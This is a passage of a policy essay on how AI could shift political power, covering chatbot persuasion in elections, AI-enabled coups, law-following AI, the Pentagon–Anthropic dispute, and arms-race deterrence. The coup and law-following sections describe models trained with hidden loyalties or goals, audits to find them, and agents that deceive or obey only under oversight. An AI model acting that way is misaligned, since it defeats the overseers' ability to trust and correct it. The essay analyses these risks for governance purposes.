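Trammell and Patel suggest that people whose labor is no longer needed could still have power if they could cause enough destruction. AI may spread that ability widely, for example by making it easier to engineer a biological weapon. Trammell and Patel hope a society could give people enough power to demand a say in its laws, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. They compare this to how some people started going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit. That balance of power would be very hard to find, since a small group could use the same destructive ability against the majority.

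A safer way to restore the missing condition would be to require human participation by law, for example by having human officials approve arrests or human juries decide serious cases. This would slow governments down, and those competing with faster rivals would be tempted to drop it. Such rules are easier to win while people still have leverage. Because studios still needed scripts, Hollywood writers won a contract in 2023, after a 148-day strike, under which studios could not credit AI as a writer or make writers use it.

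## Elections and the seizure of power with AI

People who lose their bargaining power at work can still vote, and a ruler who wants to ignore the vote still needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI might weaken both protections. Elections are fairer when persuading voters takes a lot of effort and rival parties can put in similar amounts. Constitutional limits hold partly because using force and running a government require many people, any of whom can refuse.

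### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 19 AI models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI by text for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Those who talked with the leading models moved 8.6 to 11.8 points further toward the position the AI argued for than people who had no such conversation. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short message written by the same model. In a follow-up with one model, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

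Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised their average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving them personal information so they could tailor their arguments to each person added less than half a point, although many people had feared that AI would persuade this way.

Those facts were often wrong. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive model's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when the researchers told it to concentrate on information. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling one model to make things up didn't increase its effect. A rule that required accuracy might therefore reduce false claims by campaign chatbots without making the chatbots much less persuasive.

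*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, tested whether talking with an AI changed voters' support for candidates and a ballot measure. It covered presidential elections in the United States and Poland, a Canadian federal election, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The American experiment randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to an AI that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes of conversation, the pro-Harris AI had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, the AI moved opposing voters by around ten points. These effects were larger than those of typical political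 advertising, and roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots made more false claims when they argued for right-wing positions. They attribute this to gaps in the models' knowledge, which persisted even when the researchers told the models to be truthful. An accuracy rule would therefore catch one side's chatbots more often, and that side would probably call the rule biased.

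### From surveys to campaigns

The participants were taking part in a study, and those in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A voter who gets a text from a campaign can ignore it. Suppose a campaign persuaded one voter in twenty to have a conversation, and 4 percent of those changed sides. The gap between the candidates would move by 0.4 percentage points (5% × 4% × 2, because each switch subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other). If only a third of the effect lasted until election day, the gap would move by 0.13 points. Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by almost 0.9 percentage points. This estimate of the effect is generous, because a four-point move on a rating scale doesn't mean that 4 percent of people would vote differently.

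There is better evidence that AI can change what people do once they talk to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI was more than three times as effective at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. In another experiment, it beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results.

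The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half before replying. Its normal replies were nearly 300 words long and almost instant. So AI seems to win by supplying more information than a person can. A law could limit campaign chatbots in the same way, but a campaign could still hold a million conversations at once.

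The difference in cost may therefore matter more than the difference in skill. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, or £35 for a 15-minute conversation. An AI might write 1,800 words in that time for a few pence. If persuading voters used to be expensive mainly because it took people's time, AI has removed much of that expense wherever voters are willing to chat with it.

It is less clear that one party would get far ahead of another. In the *Science* experiments, a model trained with ten times as much computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Special training also made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Challengers with little money might gain the most from such cheap tools. AI companies could create a greater imbalance, because hundreds of millions of people use their chatbots every week and sometimes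 ask about politics. No party has a comparable audience, and a company could tilt its chatbot's answers slightly without users noticing.

### The 2026 midterms and the rules on campaigning

AI was already part of American campaigning before the 2026 midterms. Campaigns have reportedly used it to hold text conversations with voters. In October 2025, the Republican committee for Senate elections released an AI-generated video of the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, speaking words he had said only to a print reporter. The video carried a small AI label. It is hard to know how many votes such methods moved, because winning campaigns have usually done many other things as well.

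AI companies and their investors also spent heavily. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation.

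Existing rules cover this spending about as well as they cover any other rich industry's. Since 2010, American companies have been free to spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Political committees must name their donors, but nonprofit groups such as Public First Action often don't have to. The public knows about Anthropic's gift because the company announced it. Even with full disclosure, voters may not know what a donor wants. In 2024 a committee funded by cryptocurrency companies spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, on advertisements that didn't mention cryptocurrency. People who dislike this already had good reasons to change campaign finance law before AI.

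If persuasion becomes cheap, limits on campaign spending could stop limiting how much persuasion candidates can buy, even if every candidate obeys them. Britain, for example, allows a parliamentary candidate to spend roughly £20,000 in the final weeks of a campaign. That pays for about 570 conversations at £35 each, or 400,000 at five pence each.

Requiring AIs to disclose that they are AIs would prevent deception about who is speaking, but it would leave most of their persuasive effect in place. California already forbids using a bot to influence a vote while misleading voters into thinking it is human. The participants in the *Nature* experiments, however, knew they were talking to an AI, and it still persuaded them.

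Letting opponents see what a campaign's chatbots tell voters would help more. Rivals can answer a false claim in a television advertisement because they can watch it, but they can't watch a million private conversations. Legislators could require campaigns to publish the instructions they give their chatbots and a sample of conversations, with voters' names removed. This would extend the public archives of political advertisements that some platforms already keep. The requirement wouldn't cover a company that slanted a general-purpose chatbot on its own initiative, since American courts would probably treat the chatbot's answers as the company's own speech.

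### How a few people could seize power

In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the quick vote was possible partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

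*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection even in established democracies. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Armies would be cautious about fully autonomous weapons at first, but they could hurry for fear of falling behind a rival. Civilian offices might be easier to automate. Governments often have legal powers that they barely use because they lack the staff, so a leader with cheap AI labor could investigate every political opponent for every minor offense without changing any law.

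The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might instruct the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass the loyalty on to the successors they help train, and an army might eventually buy weapons that contain it. Researchers have trained models to hide a goal until a particular signal appears, but nobody has shown that a hidden loyalty would survive several generations of training and testing.

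Finally, a few people might keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into an army's drones. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the largest AI company could have enough chips in 2030 for about 10²³ operations a second, and that a human brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion human-level AI workers. Restrepo uses higher estimates for the brain, which would lower the range to between 100,000 and ten million.

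All three dangers depend on AI that surpasses leading experts, and the first two also require governments and armies to put it in important positions. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions adopt AI slowly, there should be time to write rules. But the danger could become serious before an army is fully automated. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

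Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes the collapse of democratic institutions as unlikely but catastrophic and asks who will control the people who control AI. Davidson and colleagues propose dividing that control. They recommend that military AI come from several independent suppliers and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. They also want companies to share their strongest models with many parties, including legislators and auditors, so that anyone plotting a coup would face opponents with similar tools. If a model is too dangerous to release, they would still share it with people across the company and government.

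They also want auditors to look for hidden loyalties. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Every team that could see the training data succeeded, while a team that could only talk to the model failed. Audits would therefore need to cover the training data and ideally the training code, which companies guard closely. Senior executives would also need to be monitored, since they could order employees to bypass security.

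Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. They expect some to last because removing them would harm other powerful people, and because a leader who never gets an easy opportunity may never attempt a coup. This seems right for opportunists, but stopping a determined leader would require a coalition willing to act early.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

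The most direct way to restore the missing condition would be to build AI that can refuse orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. Today's models can read statutes and reason about them, whereas earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that governments should verify that AI agents follow the law before giving them any official power.

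O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks this part is workable because legal systems already recognize bodies that have duties but aren't full legal persons. She is more worried about the engineering. In experiments, AI agents have deceived people and broken explicit prohibitions, so an agent might obey the law during testing and stop when oversight weakened.

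Even a perfectly obedient AI agent would need to know what the law requires. During an attempted coup, each side usually claims to be the lawful government, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which side an AI should obey. A would-be ruler may also take power without breaking the law. In 1933, the German parliament passed a law letting Hitler legislate without it, after the government had arrested or driven out many of its opponents. An AI that followed only the text of the law might have helped him.

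Armies already have a partial answer. American soldiers must generally presume that an order is lawful, but they must refuse one that is plainly criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. The same standard for AI would block the most obvious abuses and leave doubtful cases to courts and commanders. But it would protect less than human refusal does. A plotter can't be sure how many of ten thousand soldiers will obey, because each decides separately, whereas ten thousand copies of one model would probably all decide the same way. A single mistake or clever deception could then lead the whole force to obey, which is a good reason for armies to buy models from several suppliers.

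### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Refusals also give power to whoever designs them, and this became a practical dispute in 2026. American defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

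In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would let the government exclude it from defense work, or to force it to supply Claude under a law for essential industries. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

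In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for publicly criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic had no secret access to the military's version and could not see how the Pentagon used it. Lin thought officials who feared sabotage would not have threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, or told the company after designating it that a deal was very close. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier.

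In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also worried that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, as Military Times reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim and held that weighing such risks was the secretary's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because, in her reading, the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds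 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The strongest democratic argument against Anthropic is that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. A supplier that can withhold or alter an essential technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Carvalho similarly worries that if a few AI companies came to supply much of the world's economy, they could go on strike against a country. Voters can't remove an AI company's chief executive, and Davidson and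 colleagues name such executives among the people most likely to attempt a coup.

But Anthropic didn't have that kind of power. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to one. Davidson and colleagues had hoped that contract terms would restrain governments because a government can't change them alone. But the Pentagon didn't need to change the terms, because it could cancel the contracts. It did so and barred other defense contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, which gave every other AI company a reason not to ask for similar terms.

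A law-following AI would have satisfied the Pentagon's stated demand, which was only for lawful uses. Anthropic's two limits went further than the law because the company thought the law was out of date. That view is reasonable for surveillance, because American agencies can buy large amounts of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and people were protected partly because nobody had time to read it all. AI removes that protection, but a legislature is better placed than a company to decide what should replace it.

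Congress could also require that military AI refuse plainly unlawful orders. A supplier that built in such refusals would then be following a law passed by elected representatives. Without that law, suppliers might hesitate to build them in, because the appeals court's concern about models that stop unexpectedly could apply to any AI able to refuse an order. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a defense bill before Congress in July that would have addressed part of the problem by prohibiting the government from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

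## Arms competition between states, and whether abundance would calm it

Governments have no court or election to settle disputes between them, so they rely mostly on deterrence. For now, a country needs years to build a much larger arsenal, which gives its rivals time to notice and respond. Enough nuclear weapons would also survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. Automated production could eliminate the warning time, and new weapons might make retaliation uncertain.

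### Why cheap weapons could make war more likely

Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, made this argument about both molecular manufacturing and AI. It starts with the Cold War, when people limited how fast either superpower could arm because engineers got tired, workers made mistakes, and citizens objected to the burden. A fully automated system would have none of these limits, and most countries have enough raw material for an arsenal many times larger than any in history.

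A country with self-copying factories might have a small arsenal today and an enormous one within days. Rival countries would know this about each other. Each government would be choosing not to build weapons that cost it almost nothing. Gubrud doubts that such a large gap between the weapons countries have and those they could easily build would last long. One government would start to build, slowly and cautiously, and others would notice and respond.

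Self-copying factories would make every government afraid of starting late. If the factories copied themselves every fifteen minutes, a country that started two hours after its rival would be eight doublings behind and face a force 256 times the size of its own. The race might slow only when both sides began to run out of matter and energy, perhaps within hours. Nuclear weapons created less of this pressure, because once each superpower could destroy the other, a few thousand extra warheads made little difference to the outcome of a war.

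Finally, the new arsenals would produce crisis instability, in which each side gains by striking first. The oceans and the space around the Earth have no owners, so armed machines from both sides would mix there in huge numbers. The closer together they were, the sooner an attack would hit its target. A country that attacked everywhere at once could destroy much of the opposing force before an order to fight back could arrive, since signals can't travel faster than light. Missile submarines made the Cold War safer because they were hard to find, but swarms of tiny sensors would find anything that large.

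War could start even if neither side wanted it. A weaker country might build arms in secret to compensate, then feel it had to use any advantage it gained before losing it. A stronger country might see a challenger growing fast and attack while it still could.

The fear of being a few hours late depends almost entirely on the fifteen-minute doubling time. If robot factories doubled about once a year, as Davidson expects at first, a country that started a month late would still have about 94 percent of its rival's capacity. Gubrud accepts that factories run by AI without molecular manufacturing would copy themselves much more slowly, but thinks AI alone could lead to essentially the same dilemmas. His claim seems too strong for the number of weapons, because a yearly doubling would allow time for inspections and negotiations. It is more plausible for secret advances in weapons design, which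 could frighten a rival however slowly the factories multiplied.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

Gubrud gives several reasons why a decisive lead is unlikely. Being first with a difficult technology costs far more than being second, so countries that can't afford a crash program might not be far behind. Even a country that gained a lead would have at most a few years to use it. And few politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal, even with a good chance of disarming it.

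These reasons don't refute the argument, because fear of a decisive lead could start an arms race even if nobody ever gained one. To avoid a race, governments would have to believe that such a lead was out of reach, even though nobody had tested the weapons.

States might also worry that nanotechnology could weaken their nuclear deterrents. Self-copying machines could dig shelters for a whole population or make interceptors in almost any number, and insect-sized devices might get into missile bases and disable the missiles. A threatened country could respond by making more warheads. Gubrud estimates that the United States could build hundreds of thousands with conventional technology. Radiation would probably damage nanomachines badly, so nuclear weapons might remain effective against them. The result could be a new balance of terror with far more warheads than the old one.

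AI raises the same problem without nanotechnology. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, explains that to end deterrence, a country would have to prevent retaliation, for example by finding and destroying all its opponent's nuclear weapons. Even an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 missiles would have only about a 5 percent chance of destroying them all, if the attempts were independent. AI might help an attacker most by making the attempts less independent, since one flaw in a command network could disable many missiles at once.

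Experts disagree about whether AI would weaken nuclear deterrence. Pimpale (2026) thinks a large lead in AI could undo the protection that the threat of retaliation has given since the late 1950s (*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*). Edward Geist expects AI to make deception easier, which would help a country hide its weapons (reported in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*).

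Defenders also need time to repair the weaknesses they discover. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that governments are usually very slow to modify nuclear systems, while AI might find new ways to defeat those systems much faster. It suggests preparing many different means of retaliation, so that no single discovery could disable them all, but acknowledges that this could start an arms race.

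The Cold War suggests that the most dangerous period may come before governments understand a new weapon. In Gubrud's account, American forces stayed ready to strike first well after the Soviet Union could retaliate. Both governments began to accept that neither could win only around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, thirteen years after the first Soviet atomic test. If a technology changed every few months, governments might never have that long to learn.

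### Trade as a restraint

In a 2005 article for IEET, Mike Treder argued that two things had prevented a third world war: the threat of nuclear retaliation and countries' growing dependence on trade with each other. Molecular manufacturing could weaken both. A country that made everything it needed would have less reason to stay on good terms with its neighbors. It would also be harder to monitor, because a nuclear program needs large industrial plants, while a nanofactory could test new weapons cheaply and make vast numbers of them overnight. Treder concluded that governments would need new safeguards to replace deterrence and trade.

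Part of the argument assumes that countries would become self-sufficient, which Hanson's case for specialization gives good reason to doubt. It also assumes that trade prevents war, and the evidence for this is mixed. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers in 1914. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the American government cut off supplies in 1941. A few months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, partly so that it could seize oil fields in Southeast Asia. A self-sufficient Japan would have had less to lose from a war with the United States, but also less reason to start one.

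A war in Taiwan would interrupt everyone's supply of advanced AI chips, which gives China and the United States a reason to avoid one. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

### Limiting weapons before anyone deploys them

Gubrud wanted governments to begin with a treaty banning weapons in orbit and ground-based weapons aimed at objects in space. He also wanted them to settle who owns the resources of the oceans and space before anyone can exploit them. They should promise not to use molecular manufacturing to mass-produce arms, or prepare factories to do so, and let each other monitor compliance on their own territory. He thought only an integrated security system would be enough in the long run. Countries would keep their own laws and customs but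 give up the right to defend themselves separately.

Inspectors can find a huge stockpile more easily than a small laboratory, which favors limiting mass production. But if a country could go from one nanofactory to a full arsenal in a day, inspectors would have to find the factory before it started copying itself, which would require some control over nanofactories as well as weapons. A security system would also have to survive the first serious quarrel among its members, and Gubrud expects countries to leave a weak one as soon as they start threatening each other.

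Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and preventive arms control*, proposed something less ambitious. Governments found it very hard to agree on reductions after they had deployed hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and missiles with several warheads. Preventive arms control tries to stop such weapons earlier. Researchers would study a technology, work out how armies might use it, judge those uses by a fixed set of criteria, and then design limits along with ways to verify them. The criteria cover three kinds of harm:

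- Law: would the weapon undermine arms treaties or the laws of war, or be useful for mass destruction?
- Stability: would it encourage surprise attacks or an arms race, or spread easily to other countries?
- Society: would it endanger people, the environment, political life or infrastructure, even in peacetime?

Tiny armed robots do badly on all three. They could get around the treaty against antipersonnel mines because, unlike mines, they can move. A country could hide them near an opponent's command posts before a war began, and terrorists could use them to kill one person in a building. Altmann therefore recommended banning almost all mobile systems smaller than 20 to 50 centimeters, including unarmed ones. He also recommended banning armed autonomous systems of any size. If governments would not accept that ban, he thought a person should at least make each decision to fire.

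These limits extend familiar kinds of treaty and don't require governments to believe in nanofactories, but they have fared badly. Altmann wanted to keep and update the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, but Russia withdrew from it in 2023 and NATO countries then suspended it. Russia and Ukraine have fought each other with enormous numbers of small drones, many of them less than half a meter across. Preventive limits are probably easiest to agree on for weapons that armies don't much want. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had come to depend on them, but generals had other ways to do what those lasers did, whereas they have no equally cheap substitute for drones.

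### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Another proposal, which would need no treaty, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. The sabotage could include secretly corrupting a training run or, as a last resort, damaging a data center. Each country would then avoid a reckless push for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, because it would expect the project to fail. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, echoing the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence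 Is Our Best Option*.

A formal model shows why such a threat might be useful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) first considers a nuclear standoff. A country gains by striking first only if victory is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the opponent, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the initial cost. Leaving out I, a strike with a 10 percent chance of success makes sense only if victory is worth nine times the damage of a nuclear war. The worse the war would be, the safer the standoff.

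In the paper's model of an AI race, the harm from a disaster, D, does not affect either country's decision to race. A disaster would harm everyone no matter who caused it, and a country that waited would not make it less likely, because its rival would go ahead anyway. Even the prospect of extinction would not make either side more cautious. The threat of sabotage might restore some caution, because sabotage would harm only the country that raced. But the result depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead regardless. If each country could verify that the other had stopped, waiting would reduce the danger, and neither would need to threaten the other.

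Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A government retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the harm occurred, based on a judgment about what the project might become. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says deterrence would require red lines that rivals could monitor, such as training a model with a certain level of hacking ability. Each side would also need to believe that the other was able and willing to act.

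AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's AI progress is harder than supporters of deterrence admit. Satellite photographs of a data center can't show whether the models inside have started to improve their successors. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or fail to notice a dangerous one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also notes that AI projects would need enough security to keep models from terrorists, but not so much that foreign governments couldn't watch or sabotage the projects.

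*Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better chips and algorithms will make the arrangement temporary, and warns that there is always a risk of someone not receiving the order to stand down. It acknowledges that sabotage has some merit, because delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe and because an unrestrained race could also lead to escalation.

Past attacks on nuclear programs give supporters of sabotage only limited encouragement. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret program. A computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, which delayed Iran's uranium enrichment without stopping it. Both targets were much weaker than the attackers. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program before the first Chinese test in 1964 but decided against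 it. If it would not take that risk with a poor country that had no nuclear weapons, a threat to bomb Chinese data centers today may not be very credible. A threat of covert sabotage is more credible, but a government that doesn't know who damaged its project, or whether anyone did, learns little about what to avoid.

Other strategists want to make countries less vulnerable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as submarines protected nuclear forces. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with restraint and assurances on both sides. These plans conflict with deterrence by sabotage, which works only if AI projects remain easy to damage. Resilience is the safer choice if an AI lead would bring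 large but temporary advantages, because rivals would then have little reason to attack. If a lead could bring permanent dominance, resilience might persuade a frightened rival to plan a bigger attack.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to begin a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first session took place just before Xi visited Washington in September.

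At the Washington summit, the United States and China agreed to hold the next exchange by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to create a channel to communicate about serious AI incidents. The announcement didn't specify when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported.

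Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement is close to the fallback Altmann suggested in 2005 for armed autonomous systems, but it covers only major operations. No written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's Xinhua news agency reported only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

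Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. Monitoring would be very difficult because inspectors can count missiles but can't tell from outside whether a person considered an order or merely clicked to accept a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

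The agreement might still slow a crisis, and an incident channel could help a government explain that an attack by an escaped AI was not deliberate. But neither would limit how many weapons a country builds or how fast it develops AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times.

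Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly repeated in Shenzhen that nobody can win a nuclear war. Bessent described a robust discussion about containing the growth of nuclear arsenals. No treaty has yet replaced the last one limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026.

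### Whether abundance would leave less to fight over

The plans so far try to control weapons or their use. Eric Drexler hopes that the same technologies could also weaken the motive for fighting. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he asked what rivals would do if they expected AI to multiply the world's resources a thousandfold. Each could become far richer without taking anything from the other. Such an outcome is Pareto-preferred, meaning at least one party is better off and nobody is worse off. A rival that tried to take nearly everything would risk that gain for a larger share.

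Some arithmetic makes the argument easier to test. Suppose two countries each hold half of a resource, and each values its holdings by their logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same. The total is about to grow to g times its present size. A country can accept an equal split or try to grab 90 percent, and if the grab fails, it ends up where it began. With p as the chance of success, the grab is worthwhile when

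p × ln(0.9g) + (1 − p) × ln(0.5) > ln(0.5g)

which simplifies to p > ln(g) / ln(1.8g). If the total grows by 50 percent, the grab beats an equal split whenever it succeeds more than about 41 percent of the time. If the total grows a thousandfold, it has to succeed about 92 percent of the time. Few military plans are that reliable.

The result depends heavily on what happens to a country whose grab fails:

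| Growth in the total | Failure leaves it where it began | Failure leaves it a tenth of what it began with | Failure leaves it half of an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any chance is enough | 80% | 54% |
| 1.5 times | 41% | 82% | 54% |
| 10 times | 80% | 89% | 54% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 94% | 54% |

Abundance would discourage a state from trying to seize power over its rivals only if a failed attempt would deprive it of the new wealth. Even then, abundance adds only a little caution if failure would ruin the country, as a nuclear war might, because the attempt is already not worth the risk. Abundance adds no caution if the country would get much of the new wealth even after failing. This could easily happen, because a country that lost a struggle over AI might still build its own robots a few years later.

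Drexler's written version, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, instead claims that the difference between getting 50 and 90 percent comes to seem small when the total is huge. A note to the article acknowledges that the plain logarithmic model doesn't show this. Ninety percent is always 1.8 times as much as 50 percent, so in that model the gap in value between the two shares stays the same however large the total grows. Drexler replies that most people would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. That seems right for personal spending but less obviously right for governments, which can always find a use for more ships and satellites.

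*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* assumes that leaders in effect make a single decision about the whole expansion. If thousandfold growth took twenty years, resources would grow by about 41 percent a year. A government that looked only one year ahead, and risked only that year's growth, would find a grab worthwhile if it had a 37 percent chance of success. So leaders would have to believe in abundance well before it arrived, and Drexler concedes that serious policy discussions don't yet include it.

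### Status, power and promises to share

Economic growth can't settle some of what states compete over, such as which country leads or who governs Taiwan. Drexler suggests that abundance could preserve everyone's relative position while making them all richer, so that billionaires build starships and the world's poorest people have orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy those who want to keep their place, but it offers less to a country that wants to overtake another, because China and the United States can't both be the leading power. Drexler also expects that, with great abundance, a fight over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd. It might, but the governments with claims there also care about naval bases, shipping routes and national pride.

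Some leaders also want power over other people for its own sake. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges that this remains a problem and connects it to security. If a country's share of the economy fell from half to a tenth while the total grew a thousandfold, the country would be 200 times richer, but its neighbor could have nine times its military capacity.

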